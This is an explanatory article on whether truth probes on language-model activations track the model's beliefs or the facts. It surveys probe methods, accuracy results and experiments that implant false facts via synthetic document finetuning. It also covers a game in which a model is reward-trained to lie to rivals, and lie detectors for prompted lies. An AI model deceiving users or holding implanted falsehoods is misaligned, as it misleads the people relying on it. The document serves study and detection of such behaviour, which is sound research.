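# Do truth probes on language models track the model's beliefs or the facts?

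## What a truth probe is, and when belief and fact come apart

A truth probe is a small classifier that scores a statement as true or false using a language model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes the statement. The probe uses only these activations, not the text the model goes on to write. Researchers built such probes mainly to catch false statements that a model produces, but the probes are also of interest to anyone who wants to check a claim.

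Both uses face the same difficulty because language models are sometimes wrong about the world. If a model has learned a wrong answer to a question, a probe on that model could track either that answer or the fact. If it tracks the model's answer, someone checking claims could see a correct claim get a low score because the model has learned the opposite.

### From a sentence to a hidden state

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A series of layers then rewrites these vectors. Inside a layer, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and a feed-forward step transforms each vector on its own. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state, or activation, at that layer. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and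 Mitchell, 2023) studies OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, which each have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in every hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

All of these steps use the weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The hidden states, however, are computed anew for each input. The prompt "The city of Hanoi is in" doesn't mention Vietnam, so if the model continues with "Vietnam", the association must come from the weights. A model stores knowledge in its weights only in this sense. The weights contain no list of sentences to look up, so we can find out what they lead a model to treat as true only by observing what the model does with text or examining its hidden states.

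In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a hidden state can reflect the whole statement only if it sits at the end. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced single hidden states with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true. The model's answer moved toward TRUE when the replaced state was at the city name, at the end of the statement (its last word or the full stop), or at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. A full stop has nothing to do with cities, so the effect there suggests that the model collects information about the finished sentence at that position. Marks and Tegmark took their hidden states from there. The largest model they tried, LLaMA-2-70B, showed this pattern for cities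 but not for Spanish vocabulary.

### Building a probe

The recipe starts with a set of statements, usually half of them true and half false, with labels from a reliable source. The researcher runs each statement through the model and saves the hidden state h at the last token of one chosen layer. Each statement is now a labelled point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A linear probe consists of a direction w in that space, the truth direction, along which true statements separate from false ones, and a number b that places the boundary. A new statement gets the score

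score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probe computes w·h by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The sigmoid function σ then maps the total to a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as "true".

Two common ways to find w are logistic regression and the difference of means. Logistic regression finds the w and b that best fit the labels by maximizing the sum of y·log(score) + (1 − y)·log(1 − score) over all statements, with y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false. The difference of means computes w directly by subtracting the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. The natural boundary lies halfway between the two averages.

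As a two-dimensional example, suppose the hidden states of true statements average (2, 1) and those of false statements average (0, 1). Then w = (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0). The midpoint is (1, 1), where w·h = 2, so b = −2 puts the boundary there. A new claim whose hidden state is (0.3, 2) gets w·h + b = 2 × 0.3 + 0 × 2 − 2 = −1.4, and σ(−1.4) is about 0.20, so the probe classifies the claim as false. The second coordinate has zero weight, so a claim at (0.3, 50) would get the same score. The 0.20 is not a 20% probability that the claim is true, because doubling w and b would change the score to about 0.06 without moving the boundary.

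Facts about the world enter this calculation only through the training labels. Once w and b are fixed, the score depends only on the hidden state, so a claim at (0.3, 2) gets the same score whether or not it is correct.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the model also represents another feature along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression then tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference, which helps it classify the training data. The difference of means does not tilt, and Marks and Tegmark add a correction (multiplying by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix) only when they test on data of the same kind as the training set.

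### Two early probes and their accuracy

Azaria and Mitchell's probe, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), is a small nonlinear neural network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a sigmoid output. Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly by filling templates with values from tables. To make a statement false, they used the value from a different row, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning which facts within a topic go together. The table gives accuracies at the best layer for each model, where guessing would score 50%.

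| Topic left out of training | Statements | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama 2-7b, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 81.3% | 92.2% |
| Inventions | 876 | 72.7% | 89.4% |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 62.0% | 69.4% |
| Animals | 1,008 | 60.6% | 77.7% |
| Companies | 1,200 | 81.2% | 86.6% |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 68.2% | 82.5% |
| Average | | 71.0% | 83.0% |

When given a few labelled examples and asked for a verdict, OPT-6.7b was right only about 54% of the time, so its hidden states carried more information about truth than its answers. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got nearly the same averages, 71.1% and 82.8%. SAPLMA was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated itself. Accuracy at the best layer was 63.6%, rising to 71.3% after Azaria and Mitchell used some of those sentences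 to set a stricter threshold.

Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that the probe's accuracy varies between topics because it does poorly where the model has little knowledge. They suggest that the training data of both models covers cities and companies well, and chemical elements and animals less well. They did not test this explanation.

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether all subjects share one truth direction or each has its own. They wrote simple statements about which country a city is in, what Spanish words mean, and which of two numbers is larger, along with negations of some of these and combinations with "and" and "or". They added three rougher datasets from earlier work, and a control set of text that is neither true nor false and ends in either a very likely or an unlikely token. They then plotted LLaMA-13B's hidden states, which have 5,120 dimensions, along the two directions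 in which they vary most. In these plots, true and false statements from the simple datasets formed separate clusters.

The separation between true and false statements also carried over between subjects. In the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish vocabulary statements, although the two datasets share almost nothing on the surface. Probes trained on control text labeled as likely or unlikely did worse than chance on datasets where false statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", tend to be more probable than true ones. So the truth direction does not just measure how probable the text is.

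Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses this direction. They added the probe direction to the hidden states at the end of false Spanish vocabulary statements and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE to TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a difference-of-means direction from the city statements and their negations scored 0.85, and 0.97 for the reverse change from true to false. The logistic regression direction scored 0.33 and 0.52. However, a difference-of-means direction from the control text, which contains no facts, still scored 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this result, which means that changing a model's answers is not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

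Probes did not generally transfer well to new datasets either. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA, a popular test of truthfulness. Its accuracy was 82% on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%. All these figures come from models released in 2022 and 2023 and are now out of date. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters, and found that prompted lies become easier to detect as models become more capable.

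### Four combinations of belief and fact

These accuracies don't show whether the probes track the model's beliefs or the facts. A model's stored belief is what its weights lead it to treat as true, as shown by consistent answers to differently worded questions. This definition is operational and doesn't imply that the model has a mind.

A claim can be true or false, and the model can believe it to be true or false, which gives four combinations. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give an example of the two in which belief and fact disagree. In *Believe It or Not*, they trained a model on documents that gave the usual temperature for baking a cake as 450 °F instead of the correct 350 °F.

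| In the world | The model holds it | Example | Score if the probe follows facts | Score if the probe follows beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | The Spanish word "carne" means "meat" | High | High |
| False | False | The Spanish word "fruta" means "goat" | Low | Low |
| True | False | Cakes bake at 350 °F, in the retrained model | High | Low |
| False | True | Cakes bake at 450 °F, in the retrained model | Low | High |

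The last two rows are conflict cases, and only there do the predictions differ. (A model may also hold no view at all. SAPLMA gave "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" a score of 0.05, although the statement carries the label "true", and Azaria and Mitchell suspect that OPT-6.7b was not familiar with the rare word.)

Ordinary test sets contain very few statements on which the model's belief differs from the facts, often by design. Marks and Tegmark used only statements "whose factuality our models are very likely to understand" for their main datasets, so that they could study how a model represents truth separately from how much it knows. Azaria and Mitchell required their statements to rest on information in the model's training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) discarded every question on which the model's normal answer differed from the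 facts, to test whether probes recover knowledge that a model demonstrably has. These choices were sensible for what each team was studying, but they remove the statements that could show whether a probe tracks belief or fact.

SAPLMA's test set presumably contains some conflict cases anyway, but without a record of which statements the model got wrong, nobody can separate the probe's results on them from its average. Servedio and colleagues criticize the dataset for ignoring what the model knows.

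When a test set has few conflict cases, a probe that follows beliefs scores almost as well as one that follows facts. Let c be the share of conflict cases, and let e be the probability that a probe misreads whatever it follows. A probe that follows facts has accuracy 1 − e. A probe that follows beliefs has accuracy (1 − c)(1 − e) + c·e, which is lower by c(1 − 2e). With 3% conflict cases and a 10% error rate, the two probes score 90% and 87.6%. The differences between layers and topics in the SAPLMA table are large enough to hide a gap of that size. With no conflict cases, the two probes have the same accuracy, so even a score of 100% is equally good evidence for both readings.

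The training data has the same gap, so the labels cannot determine whether the probe tracks the model's beliefs or the facts. They also cannot rule out some other things the probe might track. For example, Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that with simple, uncontroversial statements they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

### Establishing a stored belief without the probe

Testing the last two rows of the table requires evidence of what the model believes that doesn't come from the probe, or the argument is circular. Slocum and colleagues, for example, use three signs that a model really believes an implanted claim. One is that the claim's hidden states resemble those of true statements, as measured by linear probes. That is reasonable for their question, but a study of whether probes track beliefs has to leave that sign out of its definition of belief and rely on behaviour.

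The simplest behavioural test is to ask the same question repeatedly. Von Klinski and colleagues sample five answers to each question from the model in its ordinary assistant role, and treat a stance as the model's "default belief" if it comes up consistently when the model has no incentive to lie. Slocum and colleagues go further by testing whether the belief affects tasks where no one asks about it. They have the retrained model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. They then check whether the answers fit baking at 450 °F or 350 °F. They also challenge the model by telling it that its recent training contained something false, or by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Cooney built 13 models with hidden beliefs and verified each belief in the model's written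 reasoning and on tasks outside its training.

Asking a model only once, in one wording, is risky. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, had models judge the same answers under different instructions, such as "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" in place of "correct?", or with "No" standing for correct. They measured the verdicts by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). Over four such changes, the AUROC of the verdicts fell by 0.127 on average. A model can therefore appear to change its mind about an answer when it has only mishandled the new instruction.

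A model may sometimes have no single belief about a claim. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. By the definition above, that model has no clear stored belief about gravity, so its probe score on the claim would be hard to count as evidence that probes track beliefs or that they track facts.

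Conflict cases can come from a model's existing errors, or researchers can create them with a knowledge edit, a deliberate change to what the model treats as a fact. Editing by prompt puts the new claim in the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. Localized editing methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change a few selected weight matrices so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. Ordinary finetuning trains the model further on short restatements of the claim. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) instead uses many generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true.

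### Frozen and refitted probes

A probe's w and b are fitted to hidden states from before a knowledge edit, so testing the edited model means choosing whether to refit them. A frozen probe keeps the old values and tests whether the edited claim now falls on the side of the boundary where true statements fell before the edit. A refitted probe is trained again from scratch on the edited model and tests whether the claim falls on the same side as the statements that count as true in that model.

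Freezing the probe keeps it from adapting to the edit. In a related setting, *Not One Belief* (2026) fits a probe on a model's first answer in a conversation, freezes it, and follows the same questions through later turns. But a frozen probe may fail simply because the model's hidden states have been rearranged. Jang and colleagues measured this effect in a model whose weights stayed the same. Their linear probe, fitted under the question "Is the proposed answer correct?", had an AUROC of 0.815. When the question asked whether the answer was incorrect, the same probe's AUROC dropped to 0.650, while a probe fitted on the new question reached 0.805. The hidden states still contained the information, but the original probe's direction no longer lined up with it.

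The shift can be milder. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies a probe trained on plain text to statements in chat format. The probe's direction still works and only its offset changes. In the worked example, w would stay the same and b would change. All the scores then rise or fall together, so comparing two statements' scores is more informative than looking at either score alone.

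Refitting the probe deals with both kinds of shift, but the training labels can introduce a new problem. If the training set includes the statement that cakes bake at 350 °F with the label "true", the probe can learn that one exception from the label, and its score on cakes then doesn't show whether it tracks belief or fact. The training set therefore has to exclude the edited claim and everything close to it. The probe then trains only on unrelated statements, on which belief and fact still agree, and is tested on the cake claim. Unrelated statements also help check the frozen probe. If it now gives low scores both to the claim about 350 °F and to truths that the edit never touched, the likely cause is a general shift in the hidden states. If it still classifies the unrelated statements correctly and only its classification of the cake claims has flipped, the cause must be what the edit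 did to the model's treatment of cakes.

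## Why a probe would be expected to follow the model's stored beliefs

Researchers often describe truth probes as reading a model's beliefs. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), for example, describes a probe as able to tell whether a model "believes" an unseen statement. Ordinary test sets contain few statements where the model's beliefs differ from the facts, so support for that description has to come from how a probe computes its score. That argument is fairly strong, but it rests on assumptions that only experiments can check.

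### How a fact can reach the score

A probe's score depends only on h, which the model computes from the text and its weights. Suppose a country moves its capital a month after a model's training ends. The statement naming the old capital is now false, but its text and the model's weights haven't changed, so h is the same. A probe trained before the move therefore gives the statement the same score as when it was true.

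Facts can therefore influence the score only through the weights, the text, the model's inferences from the text, or the labels that fixed w and b. A bare claim such as "The city of Bissau is in Congo" contains no evidence of whether it is true, so the relevant facts must come from the weights or the probe's labels.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved a formal version of this point for BERT, an older language model. A hidden state is a deterministic function of the sentence, so it can't carry more information about a label than the sentence does:

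I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Here T is the label, R the hidden state, S the sentence, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The labels in their experiments were grammatical, such as parts of speech. Applied to truth, the inequality has the odd consequence that the sentence about Bissau already "contains" its truth value, because anyone with an atlas can work it out. The inequality leaves open whether the model or the probe supplies the geographical knowledge, and Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns a task and one that reads what the model has encoded.

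A truth probe large enough to memorize an atlas would follow the atlas and not the model. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore proposes measuring the information that a particular form of probe can use. The model's processing adds no information about whether a sentence is true, but it can make the truth value much easier to extract. A linear probe on LLaMA-13B has only 5,121 adjustable parameters, so the model has to do most of the computation that distinguishes true sentences from false ones.

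Testing a probe on held-out topics limits what its training labels can contribute. Labels on statements about cities don't show that "fruta" doesn't mean "goat", so if the probe classifies statements about Spanish vocabulary correctly, the knowledge of Spanish must come from the model's weights.

Habits of wording could still carry over between topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this with a classifier given only the wording of statements, not the model's hidden states. Trained on Marks and Tegmark's city statements and their negations, the classifier scored 0.50 on negated Spanish vocabulary statements, no better than guessing. Probes on the two larger LLaMA-2 models scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same test.

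Researchers can even find a truth direction without any labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Across six models and ten datasets, this method answered yes-no questions 4% more accurately on average than the models did when asked directly. The method used no correct answers, so its accuracy must have come from the models and the text of the questions.

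### What the labels leave open

A probe's training labels record what is true in the world, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they are not a faithful stand-in for what a model knows. The labels therefore push the probe toward the facts, but only very weakly, because the training data contains so few cases where the facts and the model's beliefs conflict.

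Suppose a probe is trained on 1,000 statements, half true and half false, and the model is wrong about 20 of them, 10 in each half. Suppose also that the hidden states have a component that is +1 when the model believes a statement is true and −1 when it believes it is false, and that the 20 statements don't otherwise differ from the rest. The average of this component is (490 − 10)/500 = 0.96 over the true statements and −0.96 over the false ones. The difference of means is therefore 1.92, compared with 2 for a model without errors. The 20 errors make w slightly shorter but don't change its direction, and the boundary stays at zero. The trained probe therefore misclassifies exactly those 20 statements, even though their training labels were correct.

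Logistic regression can do better on the training set. In 5,120 dimensions, a linear boundary can fit almost any assignment of labels to 1,000 points, so the probe can match the labels on the 20 errors by using features specific to each statement. Those adjustments don't help with new statements. The exception would be if the model's errors shared a feature that showed up in the hidden states, such as sounding like a popular myth. The probe could then learn to score myths lower even when the model believes them.

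In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a related ambiguity in a game where the labels a probe might track are easy to separate. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be reading either one.

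The ambiguity had large effects. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B by reward until it answered rivals falsely every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations, so it ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards. Its AUROC for the prescribed answer was therefore 0.994, since that answer was always the opposite of the true bit. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were each 100% accurate on new ally conversations, but their AUROCs for the true bit in the same rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986.

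The same arithmetic applies to belief and fact in conflict cases, where a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 for belief has an AUROC of 0.1 for fact. But Jayabahu's remedy of training on both ally and rival conversations may not work here. It gave a probe with an AUROC of 1.000 for the true bit, which was possible because the bit was in the prompt and the model's hidden states still contained it. When a model has learned a wrong fact, its hidden states may not contain the right one at all. In that case, adding correctly labelled conflict cases to the training set can't help a probe find it.

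A third possibility is that a probe tracks the answer the model is about to give. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) separates this from stored knowledge by using models that answer differently depending on whether "Alice" or "Bob" appears in the text. Probes trained on Alice's answers in Alice's contexts still predicted her answers in Bob's contexts, even though the model's own output changed. These probes seem to track something more stable than the next answer. Jayabahu's results fit this if the layer matters, because in the models whose final-layer probes ranked the bits backwards, probes at earlier layers, also trained only on ally conversations, still identified the true bit.

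### How a truth direction can form in training

None of this explains why a model would have a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a tiny language model that develops one. Its training sequences have four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct. Otherwise, both are random.

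The first attribute therefore helps to predict the second. In the main experiments, ρ was 0.99 and there were 512 attributes. A model that ignores the first pair does best by always giving g(x′) a probability of about 99%. After a wrong first pair, however, y′ is random, and g(x′) has only a 1 in 512 chance. A model that registers the mismatch can spread its probability more evenly and so reduce its loss, the average penalty for poor predictions. With very many attributes, the saving approaches

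−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits per sequence.

This saving is 1 bit when ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when ρ = 0.99, which was still enough for a truth direction to form.

In the simplest version of the model, the attention step averages contributions from the tokens so far. After training, a subject adds its memorized attribute and subtracts itself, while an attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. For "the capital of France, Paris", these contributions all cancel. For "the capital of France, Rome", they leave Paris and the capital of Italy with plus signs, and Rome and the capital of France with minus signs.

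To see how this becomes a direction, suppose every contribution has size 1. Averaging over two tokens then gives each leftover piece a size of ½. The vector also has a component of size 1 for the current token and another of size 1 for its position in the sequence, so its squared length is 2 after a correct pair and 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3 after a wrong one. The model then normalizes the vector by dividing it by its length, so the position component becomes 1/√2 (about 0.71) after a correct pair and 1/√3 (about 0.58) after a wrong one. A linear probe that reads only this component, with its boundary at 0.65, separates all correct pairs from all wrong ones.

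The model memorized the attributes within the first 1,000 batches of training data. A linear probe suddenly became able to separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the model learned to lower the probability of g(x′) after a wrong first pair. This order makes sense because the model can't detect a mismatch with an association it hasn't memorized.

In this model, a claim is "true" if its attribute matches the one the model has memorized for that subject, which is the one that appears most often in training. If the training data had consistently paired the capital of France with Rome, "Rome" would cancel, "Paris" would leave the four pieces behind, and the probe would classify the correct claim as false. This follows from the construction and is the clearest reason to expect a truth direction to follow stored beliefs.

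The evidence that large models work the same way is only partial. Ravfogel and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B gave the correct final word of a factual sentence a much lower probability after false sentences than after true ones, by a factor of about 4.5 when two sentences came before it. They also examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training. After 1,000 steps, the model correctly completed fewer than 1% of the test facts, and a probe for whether the surrounding statements were true had an AUROC of 0.467. By the end of training, the figures were 87.5% and 0.831. The model's factual knowledge and the truth signal rose together instead of in distinct phases, and normalization did not appear to create the signal in Pythia.

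Another assumption in the toy model is that false statements tend to occur near other false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues support this with labelled news articles, in which two events from the same article were both marked "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label covers events reported as not having happened, and such reports can be true, so the data is weak evidence that false statements cluster.

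### When an internal state counts as a belief

A match between a probe's scores and a model's answers would still be weak grounds for talking about belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

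Accuracy means that the decoded values are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. This standard is a starting point for interpretation and does not by itself favour the view that probes track facts. Someone learning to understand a foreign speaker first assumes that the speaker is right about simple things, such as whether it is raining, and can later find out what the speaker gets wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence, but decided that this would be too hard to test. They note that people control a model's evidence and could play a "Cartesian demon", Descartes's imagined deceiver, by feeding it falsehoods. A knowledge edit does almost exactly this, so after an edit it makes sense to apply the accuracy standard only to claims that the edit did not change.

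Accuracy alone can't show that a probe has identified a belief, because other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any practical test set. In earlier work, when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a dataset of common facts, the accuracy of probes like SAPLMA fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

To be coherent, a probe's scores must be consistent with logic and across rephrasings of a claim. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe shouldn't give high scores to both "even" and "odd". However, a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent, so coherence doesn't show that a probe tracks the model's own beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds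 little exact coherence in real models, and treats probe probabilities as estimates of how strongly a model's representations support a claim, not as direct observations of its confidence.

A representation is uniform if the same way of decoding it works across topics. Any test that trains a probe on unrelated statements and then applies it to a conflict case depends on uniformity. The evidence so far is mixed. Marks and Tegmark's probes trained on number comparisons also worked on Spanish vocabulary, but the truth direction for city statements seemed to differ from the one for negated city statements.

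The last standard, use, is that the model relies on the representation when it produces its output. A probe's accuracy can't establish this, so researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes in the right way. In Jayabahu's game, the probe read the true bit perfectly from the reward-trained Gemma model, but adding the probe's direction to the hidden states made at most 2 in 1,000 of the false answers truthful at the strengths tested.

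A probe score can therefore meet the first three standards if the test statements are chosen well, but it needs an intervention to meet the fourth. Coherence may be the most useful check for conflict cases. If a probe reads the retrained baking model's belief about cakes, it should give high scores to "Cakes bake at 450 °F" and "Cakes bake at over 400 °F", and a low score to "Cakes don't bake at 450 °F". A high score on the first sentence alone might reflect only how often that sentence appeared in training.

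### Two stored answers, or an answer worked out on the spot

The argument so far assumes that a model holds one answer per question, but it might hold two. A knowledge edit may add a new fact without removing the old one, and different parts of the model may then support different answers. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) hypothesises that a model's beliefs come from a bundle of internal heuristics that sometimes conflict, and proposes training a separate probe at each layer to measure the disagreement. In the toy model, a subject that contributed half of "Paris" and half of "Rome" would cancel only partly with either, so I expect both claims would fall between the clear truths and the clear falsehoods.

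The evidence is mixed on whether a model holds a single answer to each question. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger models pass consistency checks on their beliefs more often, which suggests that a single answer per question becomes a better approximation as models grow. In *Not One Belief*, different signs of a model's confidence diverged over the course of a conversation, although in Qwen2.5-7B the frozen probe moved with the answer the model kept. That last result is what one would expect if the probe follows whichever answer the model currently favors.

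A model may also work out that a claim is right without having stored it. It probably hasn't memorized that 437 × 12 = 5,244, but it may be able to calculate it. Jayabahu tested a simple version of this by replacing the stated bit with one the model had to infer, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. For the inferred bit, a probe trained on both ally and rival conversations was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to an AUROC of 1.000. A probe on an early layer would therefore miss truths the model has to work out.

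This objection applies only when a claim is easier for the model to recognize than to produce. If the model can work out the answer whenever someone asks, its answers will be consistently right, and the claim isn't a conflict case. But a model might give the wrong answer to every open question about a subject and still, on reading the correct claim, connect it with other things it has stored. The probe could then give the claim a high score even though the model's answers all contradict it. Measuring stored belief with open questions alone would miss this, so a careful experiment also has to ask the model to judge the claim itself.

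### What the argument predicts for conflict cases

If the argument is right, a probe's scores on conflict cases should follow the model's beliefs, so its AUROC for fact should be below 0.5. The prediction is strongest for bare claims on topics outside the probe's training data, where neither the text nor the labels can supply the fact the model is missing. If a probe reliably gave high scores to correct claims of this kind that the model had rejected in every wording, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

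The argument doesn't establish how low the scores should be, or that real truth directions compare a claim with stored associations, as the toy model's truth direction does. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* raises the possibility that truth probes track coherence or likelihood instead. Either could match the model's beliefs on ordinary statements but differ from them on a newly implanted one. The argument also doesn't establish whether a knowledge edit changes the representation that the probe reads. An edit could change a model's answers at its last few layers and leave the hidden states at the probe's layer almost unchanged, in which case the probe would still score the old fact as true.

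A separate problem is that text placed before a claim can change h while the weights stay fixed. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) treats a probe's score as an estimate of how strongly the model believes a claim given the preceding text. On that view, the score could differ from the model's stored belief and still reflect what the model believes at that moment.

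## Experiments that train false facts into a model and then probe it

Training a model to believe a false fact creates both kinds of conflict case, a falsehood the model believes and a fact it rejects. Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false facts, and for most of them a probe classified the falsehood as true and the fact as false. An experiment with a different model and kind of probe also suggests that probes track the model's beliefs rather than the facts, though some doubt remains about what exactly the probes respond to.

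### The facts and the training documents

Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts into four classes by how hard they thought each would be to implant. Two of the classes are based on the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends.

| Class | Facts | Example of an implanted claim | What the claim conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Western intelligence faked the Berlin Wall, and the real wall dates from late 1989 | Basic knowledge |
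| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022 | Training text about one recent event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The Assad government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing in the training text |

Some of the published descriptions of the post-cutoff facts are not clearly false. For example, the entry on the June 2025 shootings of Minnesota lawmakers reads like an account of what happened. This makes the results for individual facts in that class harder to interpret.

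The team implanted each fact by synthetic document finetuning (SDF). They first wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. A language model then listed types of document that might exist in that world, generated ideas for specific documents of each type, and wrote and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long, for a total of 20 million tokens. The team mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict each next token in the mixture. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

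The web pages were meant to stop the model from mentioning the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. For the same reason, every synthetic document began with a short marker that the model read but was not trained to produce.

The variety of the documents also mattered. When the team instead trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the description, the model answered direct questions about the fact just as well but used it much less in indirectly related tasks. A probe result from a model trained on paraphrases could therefore reflect little more than the model's familiarity with the wording.

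For comparison, the team tried two other ways of editing the model: a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation, and AlphaEdit, a localized editing method. For the system prompt, they picked the most convincing of 20 candidates written by Claude.

### Did the models believe the implanted facts?

For SDF, there is good behavioural evidence that the models believed the false facts, except the egregious ones. The models used the implanted facts in practical tasks and rough estimates, and gave the same answers when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Their belief fell only slightly when a system prompt warned them that they had just been finetuned on something false and told them to reason from first principles.

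Longer reasoning did not help the model recover the truth either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false claim and the true one during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example it wrote that 350 °F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450 °F.

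The prompted models also used the false facts in tasks, but often gave them up when challenged. AlphaEdit tended to implant one aspect of a fact without the rest, and the edited models mostly failed to apply it.

SDF's success depended heavily on how plausible a claim was beforehand. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of how well SDF worked.

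A further test showed that a model can recognize a text as false and still come to believe its claims after training on it. The team put a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The models easily identified such documents as false when asked, but training on them still implanted the false facts almost as well as before, except for the egregious ones. Only training the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that the facts were true kept it from adopting them.

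### How the probe classified facts and falsehoods

Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the edited model's hidden states at layer 35, using 200 true and false statements from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts real entities into 14 categories such as company, artist and plant. Each statement contained a sentence about an entity, two possible categories, and then a right or wrong answer. The probe was therefore refitted after the edit, but on data unrelated to the implanted facts. The team also checked that it worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple true and false statements.

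For each implanted falsehood, they then took 40 two-option multiple-choice questions, with one option matching the falsehood and the other matching the true fact. They turned each question into two statements, one with each answer, and applied the probe to the last token of each statement. Their measure, the implanted belief rate, is the share of questions on which the probe classifies the false statement as true and the true statement as false.

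This measure is demanding, since a probe that classified every statement by a separate coin toss would score only 25%. It can also understate how often the probe rejects correct claims. Suppose that out of 40 questions, the probe swaps the verdicts on 30, rejects both statements on 4, accepts both on 2 and classifies both correctly on 4. The rate is 75%, but the probe has classified the correct claim as false on 34 questions, or 85%.

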